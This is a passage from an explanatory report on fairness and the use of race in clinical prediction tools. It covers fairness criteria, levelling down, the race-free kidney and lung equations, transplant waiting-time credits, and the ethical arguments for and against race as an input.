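Equal screening rates would bring every group to the White rate of 62%. Black people with a risk between 2% and about 2.6% would lose a scan that is likely to do them more good than harm, even though Black men have the highest rates of lung cancer and of death from it in the United States. Asian and Hispanic people with a risk between about 1.2% and 2% would gain a scan that is likely to do them more harm than good. Equal miss rates would have the same effects on a slightly different set of people.

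The harm to each person is modest. Finding one cancer is counted as worth 49 needless scans. Screening 1,000 people with a risk of 2.3% finds 23 cancers, worth 1,127 needless scans, and scans 977 people without cancer. Leaving these people out therefore does net harm equivalent to 150 needless scans. Screening 1,000 people with a risk of 1.5% does net harm equivalent to 250 needless scans.

Coots and colleagues cite a different rule, proposed by Landy and colleagues, that would screen minority groups at rates at least as high as the White rate. Black people would then keep their scans, and only the objection about low-risk Asian and Hispanic people would remain.

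Unequal miss rates can still be a useful warning. The official American guideline, which uses age and smoking history instead of a risk score, misses a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people. Some researchers therefore want to lower its smoking requirement. Coots and colleagues object that this ignores differences in risk between the groups. But their own figures show that a risk score misses the smallest share of cancers in Black people, which suggests that the guideline understates Black people's risk. If a Black person who smoked less has the same risk as a White person who smoked more, a lower smoking requirement for Black people treats people at the same risk the same way.

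### Measures of fairness and patients' outcomes

A tool can fail a fairness criterion badly without doing much harm. Coots and colleagues built two models of diabetes risk from age and body mass index, one race-aware and one race-blind. The race-blind model violated sufficiency because it underestimated risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people. Yet at the recommended 1.5% risk threshold for a blood test, the models gave 94% of people the same advice. Compared with no screening, the race-aware model raised the total benefit by only 0.2% more than the race-blind one. Most people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where testing and not testing are about equally good. The researchers assumed that the benefits and drawbacks were the same for everyone, and they left out possible harms of using race, such as stigma.

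Conversely, a tool can do better on a fairness criterion while patients gain little. UTICalc estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in children under two with a fever. Above 2%, it recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version gave Black children a lower risk. A later one replaced race with the child's history of infection and the length of the fever. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version made the share of infections caught significantly more equal between Black children and others.

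They then modelled what would happen to the children after each recommendation. The advice on catheters changed for 34 of 112 Black children, 27 of whom were newly recommended one. It also changed for 43 of the 180 other children, 35 of whom were no longer recommended one. The average expected value of the outcomes, on a scale where higher is better, was 0.950 with both versions.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anderson and colleagues valued outcomes by what an insurer or family would pay for care. A child's pain, or a parent's worry about a missed infection, counts only if it affects those payments. The gap in expected value between Black children and others also fell by about half, from 0.015 to 0.007. The paper reports this change as not significant (p = 0.44), although it is about three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally make it significant.

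### Where a single threshold falls short

A single threshold can be no fairer than the risk estimates it is applied to. The care-management algorithm that used spending as a label applied one cutoff to everyone, yet it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Its scores satisfied sufficiency for spending, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending, but not for illness, because the Black patients were sicker.

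Even with a perfect label, a tool can satisfy sufficiency while leaving out useful information. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges loan applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its scores may be accurate on average for each race, while creditworthy people in poorer areas get no loans. Similarly, suppose a screening clinic has no smoking records for Group D in the earlier example and gives all 1,000 people the average risk of 1.4%. That score is correctly calibrated, but nobody passes the 2% threshold, so the 100 people with a 5% risk go without a scan. Collecting the missing records would help them, unlike changing the threshold for the whole group.

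The threshold also depends on the assumed costs and benefits, which can differ between people. Suppose a needless scan is twice as costly for someone who loses a day's pay. With B still at 49, that person's threshold rises from 2% to 2 / 51, or 3.9%. If Black patients more often have jobs without paid leave, the formula would favor screening fewer of them, so a disadvantage at work would lead to less care. Evening appointments would lower both the cost and the threshold. Treatment can also benefit other people, as when treating an infection protects the patient's partners. In such cases, a threshold based only on the patient's own benefit will be too high.

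Scarcity changes the argument further, because the formula assumes that a clinic can act for everyone above the threshold. For kidney transplants, supply sets the cutoff, and giving an organ to one patient means that another goes without. Coots and colleagues report that in 2021 the average wait in the United States for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and that more than half of the people on the list could expect to die or leave it before receiving one. Policymakers might then reasonably want racial groups to have more equal shares, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White patient. Coots and colleagues think policymakers should face this choice openly rather than build it into an inaccurate estimate of kidney function, which could lead to the wrong treatment for patients who don't need a transplant.

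### Levelling down

A developer can make a tool meet an equality criterion by making it worse for one group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and use cancer screening to explain it. Suppose a tool finds 90 of every 100 lung cancers in White patients and 70 of every 100 in Black patients. The developer lowers the threshold for Black patients until the tool finds 80, which also leads to more needless scans. Lowering it further would lead to more needless scans than the clinic will accept, so the developer raises the threshold for White patients until the tool finds only 80 of their cancers too. This last step leaves 10 more of every 100 cancers in White patients undetected and helps no Black patient. A report that gave only the gap between the groups would still show progress at both steps, as the gap fell from 20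 to 10 to 0.

This happens because the criteria require equality but don't set a level. Finding 80% of cancers in both groups meets the requirement, and so does finding none. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and changing decisions on borderline cases in both groups reduces accuracy least. Software therefore tends to move the groups' results towards each other instead of raising the worse-served group to the level of the better-served one. Mittelstadt and colleagues showed this by running example code from two popular fairness toolkits, one from Microsoft and one from IBM, on income and credit data.

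Equalising error rates can make a model worse for every group. Zhang and colleagues trained X-ray models with three methods that penalise differences in scores between groups. With a strong enough penalty, the gaps in error rates disappeared, but the models ranked patients less well and their scores became less accurate for all groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that adjusts each group's threshold after training. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points overall and by the same amount for the worst-served group. If a model ranks one group's patients poorly, the method can equalise error rates only at levels the model can reach for that group. To worsen a better-served group's error rates to those levels, the method may have to make some of its decisions at random.

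This damage is avoidable. Yang and colleagues later found several corrections that closed gaps in missed diagnoses with little loss of accuracy at the original hospital, so much of the outcome depends on the method and how strongly a developer applies it. A developer can detect levelling down by reporting each group's error rates, as well as the gap between them, before and after a correction.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with a minimum for every group. A clinic might require its tool to find at least 85% of cancers in each. In the example, the tool would still find 90% of cancers in White patients, and the clinic would have to accept more needless scans for Black patients or find a better test. A minimum doesn't resolve what to do when places are scarce, because giving a place to a patient in one group then takes it from a patient in another. Mittelstadt and colleagues'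 objection to losses that benefit no one else doesn't apply here, because another patient gets the place.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a related rule called minimax fairness, which prefers the model whose worst-served group does best:

choose the model h that minimises the largest error_g(h) across groups g

Under this rule a developer has no reason to make the better-served groups worse. But none of the specialised methods the researchers tested beat simply training on equal numbers from each group. They recommend finding out why a gap exists before trying to remove it. The labels in their own data came from software that reads radiologists' reports. Others had already checked the software's "normal" labels for the Boston hospital against radiologists' own, and it scored only 54 on a scale where 100 is perfect. So some of the measured gap between groups could come from wrong labels, and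 a developer who equalised those error rates would be fitting the tool to the mistakes.

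## What happened when medicine removed race from its equations?

Clinical equations are a natural test of race-blind design because most have only a few inputs. Once race is removed, there is little left to infer it from, whereas a model that reads X-rays can still infer race from the images. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical students led the early campaign against them, which grew stronger after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Since then, medical societies have dropped race from the main American equations for kidney function, lung function, heart risk and birth after a caesarean. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions doing the same.

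The effects of removing race varied by equation. Adjusting for race had raised scores in some equations and lowered them in others, and a higher score can help a patient in one decision and hurt the same patient in another.

### A multiplier for Black patients

Kidneys filter waste from the blood. Measuring how fast they do this requires injecting a tracer and then collecting blood and urine for hours, so laboratories usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The estimate, called eGFR, is given in millilitres a minute for a body of standard size. A result below 60 points to chronic kidney disease. At 20 or below, an American patient can start to build up time on the transplant waiting list.

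Early studies found that Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other people with the same measured kidney function. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call that explanation a misconception without evidence. From 1999, the standard equations multiplied every Black patient's result by 1.21, which the 2009 version lowered to 1.159.

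A refitted equation without race replaced them in 2021. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it in full. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it reduces to

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

For a woman with raised creatinine, the equation uses 0.7 instead of 0.9 and then increases the result by 1.2%. The table shows each version's result for a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6.

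| Equation | If his record says Black | If it says anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black man and a non-Black man with identical blood tests got different results, and only the non-Black man could start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant. Under the 2021 equation both can, and the non-Black man's kidneys look slightly healthier than before.

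Glenda Roberts, a patient representative on the task force that recommended the 2021 equation, identifies as Black and learned from a DNA test that her ancestry was 48% African. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* recounts her point that treating her as White on that basis would have put her on the transplant list sooner.

### The delay before the transplant list

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) estimated how long the race multiplier delayed people's eligibility for a kidney transplant. They used the records of 1,658 Black American adults with chronic kidney disease, and for 311 of them compared estimated kidney function with direct measurements.

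On average, the 2009 equation overestimated kidney function by 3.1 points with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 points without it. More importantly, the errors varied with the level of function. Among people whose measured function was between 20 and 25, close to the transplant threshold, the equation's estimates were 5.1 points too high with the multiplier and only 1.3 too high without it. Among people between 40 and 45, they were almost exact with the multiplier and 5.9 points too low without it. Removing the multiplier therefore made the equation better for deciding who should join the transplant list, but worse for people at an earlier stage of the disease.

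With the multiplier, 462 of 1,616 participants fell below 20 during the study, compared with 589 who would have without it. The estimated median time to reach the threshold was 13.9 years with the multiplier and 12.0 without it, a delay of 1.9 years. Most participants never reached the threshold, so those medians depend heavily on the few people whom the study followed longest. The AAFP article describes this kind of delay as a gap of nearly two years between Black and White patients, but Zelnick and colleagues studied only Black patients and compared the same people's results under two equations.

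### Choosing a replacement

The kidney societies' task force spent ten months considering 26 ways to estimate kidney function. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists what the task force weighed, including how well each method matched direct measurements, whether laboratories could run the test, and what patients thought. Drug doses were one worry because doctors often reduce them when the kidneys work poorly, so an underestimate can leave a patient with too little medicine.

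The simplest option was to keep the 2009 equation and drop the multiplier. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, that would have raised the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, adding about 981,000 people. NYC Health Department's *NYC Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms (CERCA) Program Evaluation* (2025) cites another national estimate of 3.3 million, with 31,000 more people becoming eligible for a transplant evaluation. Both estimates show an increase, but they differ more than threefold, so they are a poor guide to how many people needed the diagnosis.

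The task force instead recommended refitting the whole equation to pooled data without race, which spreads the error over everyone. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the resulting 2021 equation tends to underestimate kidney function slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in others. Because most Americans are not Black, the equation classifies fewer people overall as having kidney disease. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites an estimate that the total falls from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. Treating everyone alike meant that some people who are not Black lost a diagnosis. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation but stopped reporting separate values for Black patients, reasoning that fewer Black people live in Europe.

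A different blood test might avoid the trade-off. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and its level doesn't differ by race the way creatinine's does. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled 12 studies and found that equations using cystatin C alone were off by an average of 0.5 points for Black participants and 0.1 for others. For creatinine equations, the errors in Black participants ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the equation and the patients. But among the patients Zelnick studied, who had more advanced disease, the cystatin C equation overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points and would not have put anyone on the transplant list sooner. The test also costs more, and many laboratories don't offer it.

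Adoption of the 2021 equation is still incomplete, and McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that it has been uneven across American health systems.

### Giving back lost waiting time

A new equation helps people whose kidneys have yet to fail, but it does not restore lost waiting time to patients who joined the transplant list late, and priority for a kidney from a dead donor depends largely on time waited. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant rules, banned race-based estimates of kidney function for listing from July 2022. A second rule followed on 5 January 2023, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. It gave transplant centres a year to search the records of the Black patients on their lists for an old blood test that would have qualified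 them without the race multiplier. Patients with such a test got the missing time back.

HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports the largest study of the results, in which Khazanchi and colleagues analysed 181,314 candidates. Centres gave 21,119 Black patients credits totalling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, close to the 1.9 years that Zelnick and colleagues had predicted. When the rule took effect, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate then declined slowly, at the same pace as for everyone else. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with credits had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

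Since kidneys are scarce, moving some patients up the list should move others down. The change for all other candidates was not statistically significant, and an outside commentator took this to mean that the policy hadn't harmed them. The figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. They show 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if every extra kidney for Black candidates had come from the other candidates, the others' transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a complete swap is unlikely but a partial one is possible. A growing supply of kidneys over the same period would have softened any loss.

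OPTN's figures show why a comparison group matters. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the chance of a transplant within a year of listing in the year before and the year after the July 2022 ban, and death rates in the two years before and the two years after.

| Group | Transplant within a year, before | After | Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | After |
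|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

Black candidates' chance of a transplant rose by 3.2 percentage points, but so did Asian candidates', although the multiplier had never been applied to them. Deaths fell in every group, and Li warns that the new rule may not explain the fall among Black candidates. The report's stronger evidence concerns how people qualified, where the changes were exactly those a corrected equation should produce. The share of new Black candidates who qualified for waiting time by being on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood after the kidneys fail, fell from 63% before the ban to 52% afterwards. Nearly all the rest then qualified through a blood test. The share of Black recipients who got their kidney before they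 needed dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15%.

A coalition of twelve health systems in the Philadelphia region, convened by the insurer Independence Blue Cross, switched to the race-free kidney equation, and 721 patients joined the transplant list or moved up it. Temple Health's *Philadelphia-Area Coalition Announces the End of Race Adjustments* reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023 and attributes those transplants to the change. Some of the 63 would have received a kidney that year anyway, but there is no comparison group to show how many. The 721 figure is easier to interpret because each of those patients has a better place on the list than the old equation would have given them.

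### Patients without old blood tests

Only about a third of Black candidates got any credit, with published figures ranging from 32% to 37% depending on who counts as a candidate. Some weren't eligible because the multiplier had never kept them above 20, while others were probably eligible but couldn't prove it.

Obayemi and colleagues studied Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where the national registry had identified 274 Black patients for review. Of these, 109 received credit for additional waiting time, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died. The remaining 104, more than a third, had no qualifying blood test that the centre could find. The average credit was 2.7 years, raised by a few very long credits, including one of 21 years.

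Old blood tests may be in the files of a clinic or laboratory that the transplant centre can't search, and sometimes they were never done. Many patients first learn that they have kidney disease when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, and Obayemi and colleagues note that this happens more often to ethnic and racial minorities. These patients have no earlier result to recalculate. The credits therefore go most readily to Black patients who had regular care, and the same problem affects models trained on medical records. Jesse Schold, who found wide differences between centres in a national analysis, suggests the same cause in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). Some centres may also have searched harder. Obayemi and colleagues propose providing staff to help patients request old results and requiring centres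 to record their efforts.

### How race entered the lung equations

Spirometry, the standard lung test, measures how much air a person can blow out, in total and in the first second. John Hutchinson, a doctor who worked for a life insurance company, made the spirometer famous in 1846 with measurements of 2,130 people. In the United States, the plantation doctor Samuel Cartwright then used it to report that Black people had 20% less lung capacity, which he presented as evidence that they were fit for slavery. The Black mathematician Kelly Miller attacked such reasoning. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) describes how later researchers kept finding a gap and mostly kept calling it innate, without seriously examining poverty, malnutrition or bad housing.

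The modern correction dates from 1974, when a study of Black and White asbestos workers estimated the difference in lung function at about 13% and attributed it to body build. In 1978 the American workplace safety regulator required a race factor in lung tests for cotton workers, to stop employers from turning away Black applicants whose lungs looked small against a White standard. The practice spread slowly in clinics, and a survey published in 1990 found that 53% of the laboratories it covered applied no ethnic correction. American and European lung societies began recommending race-specific equations in 2005, and a 2012 set gave separate expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people.

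In 2023 the same societies endorsed a single race-averaged equation, GLI-Global, for all patients. Its developers weighted the data behind the 2012 equations so that each of the four groups counted equally, regardless of how many people it included. The new equation therefore has the same data problems as the old ones. At some sites, researchers had assigned the same race to every participant, and all the data on Black people came from the United States.

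### One test result, opposite interests

Suppose the 2012 equations predict that a White man of a certain age and height will blow out 3.50 litres in the first second, and that a Black man of the same age and height will blow out 3.00. The race-averaged equation predicts 3.31 litres for both. A clinic or an employer treats anything below 80% of the predicted value as a problem.

| Actual breath | 2012 equation, Black man | 2012 equation, White man | Race-averaged equation, either man |
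|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 litres | 87% | 74% | 79% |
| 2.7 litres | 90% | 77% | 82% |

With race removed from the equation, the Black man who blows 2.6 litres now fails a lung function test he used to pass, and the White man who blows 2.7 litres now passes after previously failing, although neither man's lungs have changed.

Whether an abnormal result on a lung test is bad for someone depends on how it is used. A patient with breathing trouble may benefit, because the result can lead to diagnosis and treatment. The New York report cites a study in which the race-neutral equations identified 40% more cases of restrictive lung disease, in which the lungs can't fill properly, among Black people. It also cites an estimate that the change could lead to a diagnosis for another million Black Americans. An abnormal result also helps a worker claiming compensation for damaged lungs. Horsfall and colleagues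 cite an estimate that the number of Black adults who qualify for such payments would double, while the number of White adults who qualify would fall by a quarter. The change would have little effect on waiting times for lung transplants. Black and Asian candidates would wait 4.3 days less, and Hispanic and White candidates 1.1 days more.

Firefighter applicants need a high enough lung function score to pass. Models predict that the new equation will disqualify more Black applicants and fewer White ones, the outcome that the 1978 cotton rule was meant to prevent. Patients with lung cancer may also want a high score, because surgeons hesitate to remove part of a lung from someone who seems to have little lung function to spare. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to the new equation cut the share of Black patients they would refer for surgery from 79% to 53%.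 The surgeons are right to hesitate if the lower scores mean that these patients couldn't cope with an operation, but otherwise some patients lose a chance of a cure.

These figures come mostly from recalculated records and hypothetical cases, so they show whom the new equation reclassifies, but not whose health improved. They suggest that an employer and a clinic shouldn't necessarily use the same score. A fire service, for example, needs to know whether an applicant can climb stairs in heavy equipment, which it could test directly. Race-specific scores satisfy the fairness criterion of independence, which suits hiring, while race-averaged scores come closer to sufficiency, which suits medical care.

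### The 62% assumption

Adibi and Sadatsafavi showed in 2026 that the race-averaged equation makes an assumption about why lung function differs between groups, though its supporters have described it as making none.

They start from the idea that each person has an ideal lung function, which pollution, dangerous work, poverty and similar exposures reduce. Part of the gap between Black and White averages comes from differences in exposure and part from everything else. If exposure explained the whole gap, healthy lungs would be the same size in both groups, and the right expected value for the Black man in the example would be 3.50 litres. If exposure explained none of it, the right value would be 3.00. Any value in between implies a particular share:

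implied share = (new value − old Black value) / (old White value − old Black value)

With the values in the example, the share is (3.31 − 3.00) / (3.50 − 3.00) = 0.62. The researchers chose 62% because it best reproduced the new equation's scores for 2,089 Black adults in a national health survey. For Asian adults, the share was 39%.

The implied share of 62% was a by-product of giving four groups equal weight, and other weights would have produced a different number. If the developers had averaged the Black and White values instead, the man's expected breath would be 3.25 litres and the implied share 50%.

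An earlier study, also led by Adibi, estimated from the same survey that social conditions explain 26.3% of the Black–White gap and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap. By that estimate, the Black man's expected value should be about 3.13 litres. His breath of 2.6 litres would then be 83% of normal, and the race-averaged equation would be labelling healthy lungs as diseased. If social conditions actually explain more than 62% of the Black–White gap, the race-averaged equation's expected value is still too low, and it still misses disease in Black patients.

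The 26% figure may well be too low, because a survey of adults will tend to miss exposures such as the air someone breathed as a child. The 74% left unexplained is not evidence of a genetic difference. Adibi and Sadatsafavi present the 62% as a description of how the equation behaves, and they don't claim to know the true share.

An equation's success at predicting death can't show that it describes healthy lungs correctly. Several studies compared equations by how well they predicted who falls ill, and helped persuade the societies to change. Some found that Black and White people with the same raw lung volume had the same risk of death, which suggests that the race correction was hiding risk. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately unrealistic equation that uses the same expected volume of exhaled air for everybody, whatever their age, sex or height. Among people with or at risk of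 lung disease, its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the race-averaged equation and 0.60 for the race-specific one. It does well because old people blow out less air and are more likely to die.

Hospitals have been slower to remove race from lung tests than from kidney tests. Eight institutions in the New York coalition chose to work on lung tests, and five of them were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society.

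### Birth after caesarean and heart risk

The original 2007 calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean gave Black and Hispanic women lower odds of success. In a survey that the NYC Health Department cites, about one in five nurse-midwives said that someone had used the calculator to discourage or stop women from attempting a vaginal birth. In 2021 the calculator's developers removed race and ethnicity and added a history of high blood pressure. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists endorsed the new version.

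When the New York hospitals reviewed their own practice, they found that staff barely used the calculator, yet race still often influenced how clinicians counselled women about vaginal birth. Replacing the software could not change that, so the hospitals turned to how clinicians and patients make the decision together. Temple Health promises that the new tool will give Black and Hispanic women the same opportunity as others, which assumes that the calculator was the obstacle.

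Heart risk equations show the opposite problem. The Pooled Cohort Equations often gave Black patients a higher risk than other patients with the same results, which put more of them above the threshold for a statin. Removing race can therefore leave fewer Black patients eligible, as happened under PREVENT in the Nashville records. Horsfall and colleagues describe another approach, a 2018 revision of the older equations based on a more diverse set of patients. It predicted risk better, especially for Black Americans, and narrowed the differences between Black and White patients in statin recommendations.

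### The societies that kept race

The two societies kept race to avoid losing more accuracy for some groups than for others. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons kept it in a calculator that estimates the risks of chest operations, and the International Osteoporosis Foundation defends the race-specific versions of a fracture calculator called FRAX. The foundation published its defence in reply to a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research, which had recommended reconsidering race in fracture calculators. The Philadelphia coalition lists both calculators among ten further tools to challenge. Its public case rests on race being a poor biological category, which is true but doesn't answer the societies' point about accuracy. A society that removes race has to show what happens to the estimates for each group.

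A 2024 systematic review by Siddique and colleagues, commissioned by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi summarise it, that health algorithms can narrow or widen racial disparities whether or not they use race. The agency concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical setting. It also asked researchers to rely less on simulations and to observe what happens to patients. In later guidance, a panel of 14 experts and stakeholders warned against removing race from a tool before checking how this affects accuracy and fairness in its particular use.

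The kidney reform needed both race-blind and race-aware measures. A race-blind equation stopped the delay for new patients. But to give waiting-time credits to patients whom the multiplier had already delayed, centres had to look up which of their patients were recorded as Black.

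## When is it ethical to adapt a tool to a racial group?

Adapting a health tool to a racial group is easiest to defend when the group benefits, no other group is harmed, and patients know about the adaptation and can decline it. Most of the dispute is about using race as an input to a prediction. Critics think a gain in accuracy may not outweigh the drawbacks of using race, while defenders think that giving up accuracy harms the patients critics want to protect. Changes to a tool's language, pictures or voice raise different problems, because patients can notice and judge them.

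### Objections to race as an input

A common objection to including race in a medical calculator is that it treats a social category as biology. When a patient's race changes the result, doctors and patients may conclude that the races differ by nature, and that belief can affect care far beyond the calculator.

In *What is the general Welfare?*, the economist Manski (2025) replies that a prediction needs only a statistical association. A doctor can use a postcode to predict asthma without thinking that postcodes cause it, and the same goes for race. This defends the calculator's accuracy but doesn't address the worry about what people will believe. Briggs (2022), a critic Manski quotes, concedes that it is hard to argue against using every variable that predicts the outcome. He still thinks race is "not the same as every other covariate", because it stands in for many other factors, most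 of them probably social.

A race term can also make past disadvantage look normal. If poverty and pollution have damaged one group's lungs, an equation that sets a lower normal value for that group will classify the damage as healthy, as critics said of the old lung equations. The original calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean is open to the same criticism. Coots and colleagues think that race and ethnicity probably stood in for factors the calculator left out, such as income, education and access to care. If so, lowering a Black woman's predicted chance of success makes those disadvantages a reason to be less willing to offer her a vaginal birth.

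The best reply is that an unwelcome prediction may still be true. If a woman is more likely to need an emergency caesarean, hiding this won't protect her. But if her chance of a vaginal birth is lower because staff give Black women less support in labour, the hospital should improve the support instead of treating the low chance as a fact about her. The objection is also much weaker against a score whose race term leads to more help. The race term in the older heart equations made Black patients more likely to qualify for statins, so any disadvantage that had raised their risk counted in favour of treating them.

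Racial categories also fit many people badly. If a calculator gives Black patients four extra points, a patient with one Black parent gets four or none, depending on which box a clerk ticks, and both are wrong if the right number is two. Were and colleagues point out that the US government recently added a Middle Eastern or North African category, so older calculators have no term for these patients. Defenders of race terms can answer that a race-blind calculator may fit such patients no better, since it gives them an average dominated by the largest group. That is a fair answer for patients as a whole, but it doesn't help someone recorded in the wrong category.

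In an influential medical article, Vyas and colleagues (2020) warned that race-adjusted tools "may direct more attention or resources to white patients". Manski replies that this is a factual claim with little evidence behind it. Evidence since then points in both directions. The kidney multiplier delayed Black patients' access to the transplant list, while removing race from the heart equations reduced statin eligibility among Black patients in Nashville.

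### The case for race as an input

Manski's argument for using race is about information:

1. A doctor should do what is best for each patient, given what the doctor knows.
2. Extra knowledge can't make the best available decision worse, because the doctor can always ignore it.
3. For some illnesses, race changes the estimate of risk even after the doctor has considered everything else on record.
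4. So a doctor who knows a patient's race can do at least as well as one who doesn't, and sometimes better.

Suppose a treatment does one unit of harm, on average, to each of 900 people in Group A and five units of good to each of 100 people in Group B. A doctor who can't tell the groups apart has to treat everyone, for a total of 500 − 900 = −400, or no one, for a total of 0, so treating no one is better. A doctor who knows the groups treats only Group B, for a total of 500, without harming Group A. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski and two co-authors conclude that patients of all races are better off when race helps guide decisions, even if the records measure it imperfectly. They reach the same conclusion when they allow for prevention that addresses the social causes of disease.

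Including race in an algorithm can also correct for poor records. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research by Zink on family history. If a group has had less access to diagnosis, a record with no family history of cancer is weaker evidence that a patient's relatives did not have cancer.

An invented example shows how including race in a risk model could help. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 200 have a relative who had a particular cancer. Those 200 have a 20% risk of that cancer, and everyone else has a 4% risk. Clinics have recorded the relative's cancer for 180 of the 200 in Group A but only 100 of the 200 in Group B. Among people with no recorded family history, the average risk is therefore about 4.4% in Group A and 5.8% in Group B, and a model that includes race could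 account for this difference.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded family history | 820 | 900 |
| Of these, people with an affected relative | 20 | 100 |
| Expected cancers | 36 | 52 |
| True average risk | 4.4% | 5.8% |

A race-blind tool would give all of these people the pooled risk, 5.1%. A clinic that scans people above 5.5% would scan none of them. A race-aware tool would recommend scans for Group B without assuming any biological difference.

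Manski's argument depends on the doctor knowing the true risks, and a race term estimated from records full of missed diagnoses won't provide them. The argument also assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect another's, which is false for donated kidneys. And it leaves out harms beyond a patient's own health, such as stigma.

Those drawbacks matter more when the gain is small. In the diabetes example that Coots and colleagues studied, using race changed the advice for only 6 of every 100 people, but any harm from using race at all would affect all 100.

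*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), which used heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer as test cases, found that the gain from race-aware risk models can be larger when care is scarce. One reason is that rationing moves the cutoff far above the risk at which a scan does as much harm as good. If a clinic can scan only a few people, a patient with an 8% risk who loses a place to someone with a 5% risk misses a valuable scan. The analysis assumes that the race-aware models estimate risk accurately, which critics doubt.

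### Audit, replace, or keep where a group gains

A middle position is to use race to check a tool for errors, replace it with a more direct cause where developers can measure one, and keep it as an input only where a group benefits. *Removing harmful race-based clinical algorithms*, a Digital Medicine Society toolkit for hospitals, recommends replacing a race-based tool once there is evidence of harm, and allows the replacement to use race.

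Auditing requires a hospital to record race without giving it to the model. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models with and without race that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted. It found that including race might lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission, and suggested that race may be better suited to auditing. Doctors decide who is admitted, so a model that uses race can reproduce past differences in how doctors treated patients. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, add that hospitals should tell patients when they collect race only to check a model.

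Replacing race with other variables works well in some datasets and less well in others. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this by adding body measurements and immigration status one at a time to models that predict lung function, and checking at each step how much race would still improve the prediction. The table shows how much adding race reduced the average error for Black people in a British and an American dataset.

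| Inputs so far | UK Biobank | US national survey |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Plus sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Plus waist size | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| Plus immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

For White people, adding race never cut the error by more than 3%. In the American data, race added almost nothing once the model included sitting height and waist size, although its contribution rose again when the researchers added immigration status. In the British data, race still cut the error by a quarter after every addition, so the new inputs had not captured everything race stood for. Predicting someone's current lung function more accurately also doesn't show whether that level is healthy.

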